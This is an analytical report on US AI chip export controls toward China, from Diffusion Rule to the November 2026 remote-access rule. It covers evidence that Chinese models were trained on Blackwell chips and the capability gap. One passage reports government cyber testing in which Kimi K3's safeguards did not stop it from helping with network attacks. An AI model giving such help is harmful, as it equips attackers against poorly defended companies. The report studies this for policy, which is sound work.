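Developers often don't disclose which chips they used to train their models. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on that site and found no public sign of the training chips for over 40 per cent of them. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found a way to look for evidence in the models themselves and published the results through his research group, Unemployment Labs, in a report dated 12 November 2026.

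Training begins by setting a model's weights to random numbers. The software generates them from a starting number called a seed and divides the work among parallel workers on the chip. The number of workers depends on the chip's design and determines where each random number lands. *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, by Kasanmascheff, gives an example in which one of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, while one of 40 would fill positions 1, 41 and 81. Some weights never change in training, such as those reserved for symbols that the training text doesn't contain. These weights keep the original pattern, and anyone who downloads the model can examine it.

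DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout, then tried to recreate the surviving numbers on real chips. An H100 reproduced the numbers in DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024. A B300, one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows he had selected from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's rows. In all, six 2026 models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell layouts. An AMD chip with half its processing units switched off could produce the same layouts, but DePue ruled out that explanation for V4-Flash and thinks it very unlikely for the other five.

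This is strong evidence that the developers had access to Blackwell chips, which they could not buy in China without a US licence. It is weaker evidence about the training that followed, because the pattern shows only which chips produced the starting values. It also doesn't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law, as the group acknowledges in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. The developers may have rented the chips abroad, which Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* understood to be legal. The group also says it has little confidence in its estimates of how many chips each developer used.

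US officials had already made similar accusations without publishing technical evidence. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that one official said DeepSeek's Blackwells were probably in Inner Mongolia, which would mean someone had moved them into China. The US government also says Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded.

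### How far behind Chinese models are

DeepSeek's early models persuaded many people that the controls had failed. In February 2025 its R1 model came within 5 points of the best US model on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Chinese developers have stayed close on that measure. In March 2026 the best Chinese model had 1,464 points and the best US model 1,503, a gap of 2.7 per cent, according to Stanford AI Index figures that Heffernan quotes. But voters may not notice differences that matter only on hard problems.

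The gap is several months. The most recent estimate, reported in October 2026, is IFP's 6.5 months, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The UK's AI Security Institute looked only at models with published weights, the best of which are Chinese. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported in July that the institute found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

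Moonshot released Kimi K3 that month. The British institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model's hacking abilities, and NIST published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. The table combines results from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* with two from The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

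| Test, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| Code Arena: Frontend (human votes on web code) | 1,679 points | 1,631 points |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (expert mathematics) | about 39% | close to 90% |
| ExploitBench (turning known software flaws into attacks) | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| The Last Ones (simulated attack on a company network) | 17 of 32 steps | 28.5 of 32 steps |

Kimi K3 led when people judged web pages but trailed badly on the hardest technical work. On ExploitBench, the US models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, so the scores measure the models' capabilities rather than what the public can get from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and the testers concluded that it could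 attack small, poorly defended companies by itself once it had a way in. The chip controls had at most delayed the spread of the ability to carry out such attacks.

A shorter lag in months does not always mean a smaller gap in ability. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger TheZvi guessed that the model was about six months behind, a shorter lag than its predecessors had, but added that AI now advances more each month than it used to. Six months could therefore cover as much progress as nine once did.

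IFP calculated that a 16-fold compute advantage should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, twice the lead it observed. Ho and colleagues' measurement of how much capability rises with compute implies a similar lead, about 10 months. IFP attributes the shortfall to distillation, but good Chinese engineering or an error in the 16-fold figure could also explain some of it.

### Training, serving users and experiments

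Chinese developers' clearest complaints are about serving users. A few days after releasing Kimi K2 in July 2025, Moonshot publicly admitted that it was very slow. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* concluded that the restrictions had "bitten the hardest" in serving users, with usage limits and dropped connections becoming common. A year later, early users of Kimi K3 also found it slow and hard to access, though its size (2.8 trillion weights) and sudden popularity would strain any company.

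The demand estimate fits this account, since serving users makes up about three-quarters of the 558,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk's analyst thinks China needs at minimum. The shortage hurts Chinese companies more than their users, because foreign firms can run the published weights on their own chips. Chinese models often top the usage rankings at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

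Huawei's new chips should ease this problem first, since they are suited to running models. Chinese developers have met much of their need for training chips by renting them abroad. They have evidently found enough for individual large training runs, though probably not for runs on the scale that Colossus 2 allows.

The effect of chip restrictions on experiments is the least documented. Researchers test ideas in many smaller runs before a large one, and companies rarely publish how many of these runs they gave up for lack of chips. The effect may be substantial, because when a company needs more chips to keep a popular service running, research is the easiest place to take them from. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) describes Chinese technology leaders lowering their expectations of overtaking the United States, but those expectations don't show how much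 research was lost.

### Did the controls work?

Supporters of the restrictions can point to Huawei, which cannot get enough memory or use the best manufacturing process because US rules block its access to both. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Chinese developers have gone to great trouble to use Nvidia chips, which suggests that the domestic ones are a poor substitute. Supporters also argue that easing the rules would make a large difference. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

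Critics reply that Chinese developers narrowed the gap while the restrictions were in force, apparently using Nvidia's newest chips. They add that scarcity forced China to become more self-reliant. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the restrictions to more efficient models and wider use of Chinese chips. A Huawei executive said in 2025 that domestic companies had largely overcome the restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei's production has since nearly doubled, and it has brought forward its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027.

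Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that China can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, since it has plenty of energy. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* answers that most of the chips China makes go into things like cars and washing machines and are useless for AI. China makes only about a million suitable ones a year, and competing companies would have to pool them. Huang is right about the energy, but Epoch's production figures support ChinaTalk on the chips.

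The controls may have sped up China's shift to domestic chips, but the effect is hard to measure because China was developing its own chips for years before the AI boom, and Beijing's limits on foreign chips also push buyers towards Huawei. IFP still expects about 65 per cent of the computing power available to China in 2027 to come from US-designed chips. So far, Chinese chips have added to the country's supply but have not replaced Nvidia's.

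The controls have not kept Chinese developers from building models near the leading edge, but they have hampered them by leaving them short of memory and making it harder to serve users. How much of the Chinese lag the controls caused is much less certain. If, without them, the US advantage in training compute would have equalled its advantage in spending, about 7.5 times, then the controls account for the remaining factor of two. By IFP's estimate, that is worth three to four months, before any catching up through distillation. This is only an illustration, since one year's investment is a crude guide to training compute and the controls also affect spending.

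The November 2026 rule may provide a better test, because it restricts the foreign data centres from which China gets over a fifth of its computing power, on IFP's figures. If the lag grows in 2027 while Chinese companies keep spending and US models keep improving at the same pace, that would be much stronger evidence that the lag depends on access to chips.

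## What must buyers promise to get chips?

Between January 2025 and December 2026, the US government produced five sets of conditions for selling AI chips abroad. Two have governed real sales: the approvals for buyers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, and the January 2026 rule for China. The other three are a rule that the government never enforced, a draft that it withdrew, and a bill that Congress has not yet passed. Another rule, issued in November 2026, applies similar ideas to data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies.

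| Measure | Who it covers | What the buyer or seller promises | Who checks | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Buyers worldwide, in three groups of countries | Secure data centres, limits on where chips go, reports to BIS | BIS | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 |
| Gulf approvals, 2025–26 | Named companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia | Security, reporting, no diversion, investment in the US | BIS, with assurances from the buyer's government | Licences granted |
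| January 2026 rule | Buyers of H200-class chips in China and Macau | No military use, customer checks, limits on passing on weights | The exporter certifies, a US laboratory tests the chips, BIS may verify | In force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| March 2026 draft | Buyers worldwide, in steps by number of chips | Government assurances and, for the largest buyers, investment in the US | BIS and the buyer's government | Withdrawn 13 March 2026 |
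| AI OVERWATCH Act | Buyers in China and other "countries of concern" | No support for military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking work | BIS certifies, Congress reviews | Cleared for the defence bill; not yet law |

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, to most of the Middle East and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. The new rule extended this requirement worldwide but relaxed it according to the buyer's country.

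The rule let 18 close allies, such as Japan and Germany, import chips more or less freely. It amounted to a ban for 25 embargoed destinations, of which China mattered most. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* describes a middle group of all other countries, where BIS would approve exports up to a limit. The limit was about 50,000 H100s per country until the end of 2027, and a government could double it by reaching an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,500 H100s for 90 days, so 50,000 would have been enough for one, but only if a single developer got most of the country's allowance.

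Small buyers could each receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s at 15,800 TPP per chip. Running for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of the same training run. This exception was generous for a university or a hospital, but of little use to anyone hoping to build an advanced model, unless the buyer saved up several years' allowance or set up several companies to claim it.

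A company that wanted more could apply to become an approved data-centre operator, or "validated end user". Companies from the US and the 18 allies could seek "universal" status, which let them build data centres in most of the world without a licence for each shipment. Companies with this status had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in the US and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the US. "National" status was open to companies from the middle group as well, and let an operator buy up to about 320,000 H100s for one country by the end of 2027.

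These operators had to protect their networks to the standard that the US government sets for its own most sensitive unclassified cloud data, control access to their buildings, vet their staff and report to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule, but allowed a year for three of the operators' requirements. It said the rule would encourage "responsible diffusion and use of AI". In practice, the operators' duties concerned where the chips were, who could use them and how well the operators guarded their sites.

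Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that the rule covered model weights as well as chips. It was the first US export control on weights, and it applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP unless their weights were published.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with other countries. Several large US technology companies also objected to the rule, though some AI companies supported it. BIS told its officials not to enforce it, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it eighteen months later, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). There is therefore no record of how well operators would have kept their promises, or how closely BIS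 would have checked.

### Bargains with Gulf governments

The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in the Diffusion Rule's middle group, and both planned data centres that would need far more chips than the basic country limit. After the Trump administration dropped the rule, it negotiated with both countries directly.

The UAE and the United States agreed on an AI partnership in May 2025. According to the White House, the UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion. It also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that BIS had issued the first licences for Nvidia sales under the agreement, after the UAE made plans to match them dollar for dollar with investment in the United States. The next month, the Commerce Department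 approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for each of two state-backed companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Both had to meet strict security and reporting requirements.

Each company could buy at least as much computing power as about 80,000 H100s, roughly the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, because a chip of that generation does more than twice as much arithmetic as an H100.

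An assurance from a government can be worth more than one from a company, because a government can pass laws against diversion and has a wider relationship with Washington to protect. In the Gulf, though, the state also backs the buyer, so the government has an interest in the company it vouches for. The Commerce Department has published the security and reporting terms only in outline, so outsiders can't easily judge what would count as a breach, although they can observe the investment more easily.

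In March 2026, US officials considered a system of this kind for the whole world. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) describes a draft that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to any country, including the allies that the Diffusion Rule had mostly exempted. Press reports said the requirements grew with the size of the installation. Buyers of up to 1,000 chips would have gone through a fairly simple review. Larger installations, of up to 100,000 chips, would have needed assurances from the buyer's government. If one company had more than 200,000 chips in a country, the government there would have had to make stricter security promises and invest in American AI.

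On 13 March a government website listed the draft as withdrawn, without giving a reason, and an official said that any discussions had been preliminary. The draft is evidence of little more than what some officials wanted.

### The January 2026 rule for China

The Trump administration allowed chip sales to China that its predecessor had blocked. The January 2026 rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits are close to the specifications of chips already on the market. The Bureau of Industry and Security names two chips that fall below them. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800, and AMD's MI325X comes just under both limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000. Nvidia's B200, from the next generation, exceeds both, with a TPP of roughly 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000.

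BIS reviews applications for chips below the ceilings case by case only if the chips go from the United States to a buyer in China or Macau. It kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries and for Chinese-owned companies outside China and Macau. A Chinese company can therefore apply for H200s on easier terms for use in Shanghai than for its own data centre in Malaysia.

The 50 per cent cap on exports to China is looser than it sounds because it is measured against all American purchases since the chip first went on sale, including those made before the rule existed. The allowance also grows with American sales. Saif Khan, a White House technology official under President Biden, estimated in The News International's *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* that the rule would allow about two million chips, which he said equalled the computing power of a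 typical leading US AI company. The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.

Promises about conduct reach BIS through the exporter. The exporter must describe the buyer's customer checks and list any remote customers the buyer expects from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. Khan expected BIS to have difficulty enforcing the checks on Chinese cloud companies' customers. BIS's paperwork estimate does not suggest a thorough process, either. It predicted 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of work for applicants in total. That is about 17 minutes per application, which is not long to document a cloud company's customer checks, though agencies produce such figures by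 formula.

If a buyer rents out its chips, both the buyer and its customers are banned from transferring model weights to undisclosed users. Neither may give a military or blacklisted party remote access to "any algorithm" trained on the chips. Read literally, the ban on transfers seems to stop a cloud company such as Alibaba from publishing a model trained on its licensed H200s, since anyone could then download the weights. The rule does not mention publication, so whether it is allowed depends largely on how officials interpret "transfer". Neither limit applies to a company that trains models on its own chips and rents none of them out.

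Individual licences carried further conditions, and some buyers were able to comment on them. *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (Khaleej Times, 2026) cites a congressional committee's summary of testimony, which says the Commerce Department shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia, and Nvidia passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The two companies suggested edits, and an Nvidia lawyer presented their position on a call with US agencies. The department replied that it has long discussed proposed conditions with licence applicants. But Nvidia was the applicant, and the edits came from the companies whose conduct the conditions were supposed to limit. It is unclear whether officials accepted any of the edits.

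### What was sold, and why Nvidia stopped

Under the rule, BIS approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips that chipmakers had asked to sell to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, or about a quarter. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports these figures from licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have added about a fifth to the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress estimated for China in 2026.

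Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that the US approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, and together they account for 31 per cent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review.

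The approvals did not necessarily break the January rule, which excludes military end users and companies on the Entity List. The Pentagon's list is separate. Still, one part of the US government was treating these companies as civilian buyers while another considered them linked to the Chinese military. A New York Times investigation, summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), found that the roughly two dozen approved buyers and server assemblers also included firms tied to blacklisted companies.

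Buyers received far fewer chips than BIS approved. None had shipped by May, and in July Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October, about 2 per cent of its revenue. That figure covers the whole Hopper generation, not just the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

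The same article reports that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. The 600,000 reportedly stored in Hong Kong are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Dividing $2.4 billion by 600,000 gives $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those chips as sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that she gave no reason. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive five days earlier, after acknowledging a relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies that she is a spy. Dilin Wu, a strategist at the brokerage Pepperstone, thought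 Nvidia might be trying to reassure regulators. Beijing's limits on H200 imports are another possible reason. Nvidia has not said that any buyer broke its promises.

Khaleej Times cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university with deep ties to the military bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US export blacklist. The article does not explain whether the chips came from a licensed buyer or a smuggler. Either way, US controls failed to keep them from a buyer that the January rule excludes by name, and a ban on named buyers ought to be the simplest condition to enforce.

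### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress has been working on stricter terms since December 2025, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. The bill would give lawmakers 30 days to review proposed AI chip sales to US adversaries. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) compares this review with the way Congress oversees arms sales. Mast's committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, despite opposition from within the White House, according to Roll Call (2026).

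*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026), proposed in June, would add a detailed version to the annual defence bill. It divides data-centre chips into two classes. BIS would have to refuse every licence for "restricted" chips, which include any with a TPP of 21,000 or more and any first marketed after 1 January 2026 with a TPP of at least 4,800. The lower limit for newer chips would prevent Nvidia from getting around the ban by designing a chip just under 21,000. The H200 was marketed before 2026 and falls below the higher limit, so it would count only as "covered", and BIS could still license it after a review by Congress. But the amendment would cancel existing licences for sales to China, and BIS would have to refuse new ones until two weeks after the government gave Congress a national AI strategy.

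For each covered sale, BIS would have to certify that there were enforceable ways to ensure that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support, even indirectly, certain work for its government, including military and intelligence activities, surveillance and hacking. The January rule is narrower. It concentrates on military and weapons uses, relies on the exporter's certification and does not mention civilian surveillance.

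BIS would also have to explain how its conditions dealt with any law in the buyer's country that requires companies to help the security services, as China's does. It is hard to see how an official could honestly certify that a large Chinese technology company will never indirectly help the state, so the certification requirement might work as a ban even where the bill formally allows a sale.

Congress would find it hard to block a sale. Lawmakers would have to enact a joint resolution before the 30 days ran out, and the president, whose administration had proposed the licence, could veto it. The review might have more effect by giving Congress advance notice of a sale. In 2026, the committee published the licensing records six months after the last approvals they covered.

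Under the June text, an American company that qualified as a "trusted United States person" could send covered chips to its own data centres in most countries without a licence. To qualify, it would have to meet security standards, check its customers, pass an annual audit or attest to its compliance, and keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. Owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10 per cent of the company. These terms resemble those of the Diffusion Rule's universal status, but they would initially cover only American companies, and BIS would only have to consider extending them to allies.

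WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks then had a version of the bill included in the Senate's defence bill in July. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's had stalled, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. That left congressional leaders to negotiate a final package.

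Not everyone in the administration wanted tighter limits. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House support, to keep a different chip bill out of the defence package. Eastland reported on 4 December that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, had agreed the day before to include the AI OVERWATCH Act in this year's package. The package would also include the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips, and the Match Act, on chip-making equipment. Both chambers still had to pass it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

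The negotiators had not yet released the final text, and accounts of it differ. Eastland writes that the bill would ban sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. The June text has no end date for the ban, but it would let BIS change the technical limits 24 months after the government delivered its AI strategy. Both accounts could be right if the negotiators shortened that period to 18 months, because the ban would still have no end date but BIS could later raise the limits to let some chips through. According to both accounts, the bill also restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, which Mast's June amendment did not.

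### How many conditions concern safe development?

Most of the terms in these five measures belong to one of the four kinds of condition set out earlier.

| Measure | Who the buyer is | What the buyer promises | What the chip allows | What the buyer gives in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Country group, approved operators | Site security, limits on location, protection of private weights | Performance decides which chips need a licence | Nothing |
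| Gulf approvals | Named companies | Security, reporting, no diversion | No published limit | Investment in the US |
| January 2026 rule | No military or blacklisted buyers | No military use, customer checks, limits on passing on weights | Ceilings on TPP and bandwidth | A 25 per cent fee, under separate measures |
| March 2026 draft | Any buyer, with duties set by number of chips | Security, backed by government assurances | No reported ceiling | Investment in the US, for the largest buyers |
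| AI OVERWATCH Act (June text) | Country of concern, trusted US companies | No help to the state's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking work | Ban above set performance levels | Nothing from Chinese buyers |

The volume caps and the protection of American supply do not fit any of the four.

None of the published terms requires safety tests or any other part of safe development. The full terms of the Gulf licences are not public, so they could include such a requirement.

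A few conditions come close to requiring responsible use. The Diffusion Rule's control on weights would have made it harder to steal a powerful model, but it did not depend on whether the model was safe. The AI OVERWATCH Act covers surveillance and hacking, which a buyer does with a finished model, but only when they help a rival state. On its face, the January rule would not prohibit a Chinese developer with its own licensed H200s, none of them rented out, from training a model that hacks as well as Kimi K3, leaving out the safeguards and publishing the weights.

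These conditions do not apply to the largest buyers. A company that installs chips in the United States does not need an export licence, so the American developers of the most capable models can get chips without promising BIS anything about how they will use them.

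## Can rented computing power carry the same conditions?

An export licence applies to a shipment, and a customer who rents chips receives no shipment. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia lawfully bought 5,000 AI chips in early 2026. A developer in Shanghai opens an account there, uploads its training data, runs the chips for three months and downloads the finished weights. The chips never leave the building or change owner.

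US officials long held that export law did not cover rented computing power. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this view to an advisory opinion that BIS issued in January 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that a company providing computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user.

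The distinction mattered much more once chip restrictions gave Chinese companies a reason to rent. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, buying far more than the size of their economies would suggest. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese developers were renting the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad in 2026.

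In October 2023, BIS wrote that it was "concerned" about rented computing and was considering a response. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* explains that the AI Diffusion Rule then tried to close the gap indirectly. Under the rule, BIS would have presumed that certain rentals to Chinese customers led to an unlicensed export of model weights. The Trump administration later abandoned the rule.

### How the November 2026 rule works

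BIS addressed the problem again in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS is still collecting comments. BIS's announcement describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads the wording as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

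The main provision still regulates the hardware. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from Macau or 22 countries under US arms embargoes. Those countries include China, Russia and Iran. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese.

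The 12 million threshold applies to the computing power the data centre supplies to covered companies, not to its total size. A site with 100,000 chips could rent 700 H100s to a Chinese company and stay below the threshold. Covered customers appear to count together, so two Chinese companies renting 400 H100s each would exceed it.

BIS adds up the computing power that covered companies get from "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several buildings. Linked data centers are separate sites whose networks let them share resources and balance workloads as one system, whether the link is physical or digital.

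In export law, "knowledge" of a prohibited use includes being aware that it is highly probable. To show that it lacked knowledge, a supplier must find out how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone from a listed country owns or controls them, even indirectly. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, and the supplier ships without resolving the doubt, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

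Holland & Knight report that the control can also apply when a data centre serves a non-Chinese company that is training AI models for a Chinese company or providing models to one. If it didn't, a Chinese developer could hire a firm in Singapore to rent the chips and do the training. But "providing models" is a broad phrase, and might include a European start-up that rents chips to run a chatbot and has a few Chinese businesses among its subscribers.

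The duty continues after delivery. An operator that starts supplying covered companies above the threshold needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement. Foreign data centres owned by American companies are not exempt.

The National Law Review points out that the new control does not by its terms apply to computing power rented from data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. The Shanghai developer could rent 10,000 chips in Virginia without triggering the control, although other US restrictions, such as those on support for weapons programmes, would still apply.

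Operators that were already supplying "significant" computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. An ordinary licence application can take 90 days or more, so an operator that applied on the first day could still be waiting at the deadline. BIS will decide these applications case by case, without a presumption of denial.

One notable exception covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. If the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS, a Chinese video platform could rent thousands of chips abroad to choose which clip to show a viewer next, but not to generate clips. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that systems that produce new text, images, video or software do not qualify, even if they also make recommendations.

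### Renting 600 chips and renting 900

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit of 12 million. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or 223 of its B300s, would also exceed it. The table applies the rule to a Chinese company that rents H100s from large data centres in Norway, where the destination alone does not trigger a licence requirement for the supplier.

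| What the Chinese company rents | TPP supplied | Licence needed under the new control? |
|---|---|---|
| 600 H100s at one site | 9.5 million | No |
| 900 H100s at one site | 14.2 million | Yes |
| 450 H100s at each of two linked sites | 14.2 million in total | Yes |
| 450 H100s at each of two unlinked sites | 7.1 million at each | Apparently not |

The last row could be a loophole, but more for running models than for training them. If the company used both sites for one training run, the chips would have to exchange data constantly, and BIS could reasonably say the sites were linked. But a company that serves users can run separate copies of its model at each site that do not need to communicate. Still, spreading a million H100s this way would take more than 1,300 unlinked data centres, so this could not replace most of what Chinese companies rent now.

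Even the 600 chips might need a licence if the data centre is small. A 2023 control covers exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now says this includes exports to any data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. A customer using 600 chips at a site with 1,000 would exceed that threshold.

At 40 per cent utilisation, 758 H100s can perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days and about 9.5 × 10²⁴ in a year. The yearly figure is just short of the level at which the EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years. The 758-chip threshold therefore allows much research, including specialised models much larger than AlphaFold 2, but it rules out training an advanced general-purpose model at a single site in a reasonable time.

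The limit is just as restrictive for running models. A cluster of 758 H100s could hold at most 30 copies of a trillion-weight model at 16 bits per weight, and Moonshot reportedly sought clusters in Europe that were over ten times as large.

The threshold is less than half of the AI Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance for small buyers. That allowance applied to annual shipments, so a data centre could have built up a large stock by using all of it every year. The new limit applies to the computing power supplied at any one time, so the amount allowed does not grow each year.

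### Five countries and the UAE

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unusually high, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Officials will review applications case by case and consider how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with BIS. Four days after the rule took effect, BIS added seven firms from the region to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer.

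Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence, but their suppliers must send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, the destination, the quantity and the TPP of each product. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it needs a licence under the data-centre control to rent more than 12 million TPP of computing power to Chinese customers.

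BIS also plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion. According to Greenberg Traurig, the possible penalties include limits on imports from those countries and tighter licensing of chip exports to them. This gives the Malaysian and Thai governments a reason to supervise data centres they might otherwise welcome as foreign investment.

Chips for the UAE also need a licence, unless the US government has already approved every entity involved in the transaction. The law firm Holland & Knight lists this arrangement among the new requirements, while another firm, Greenberg Traurig, attributes it to an earlier rule that gave the UAE favourable treatment. Either way, approved companies in the UAE can get chips more easily than most companies in Malaysia.

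### Can an export agency license a service?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports, re-exports and transfers of items within a foreign country, but it does not mention renting access to them. This omission matters more for some parts of the rule than for others.

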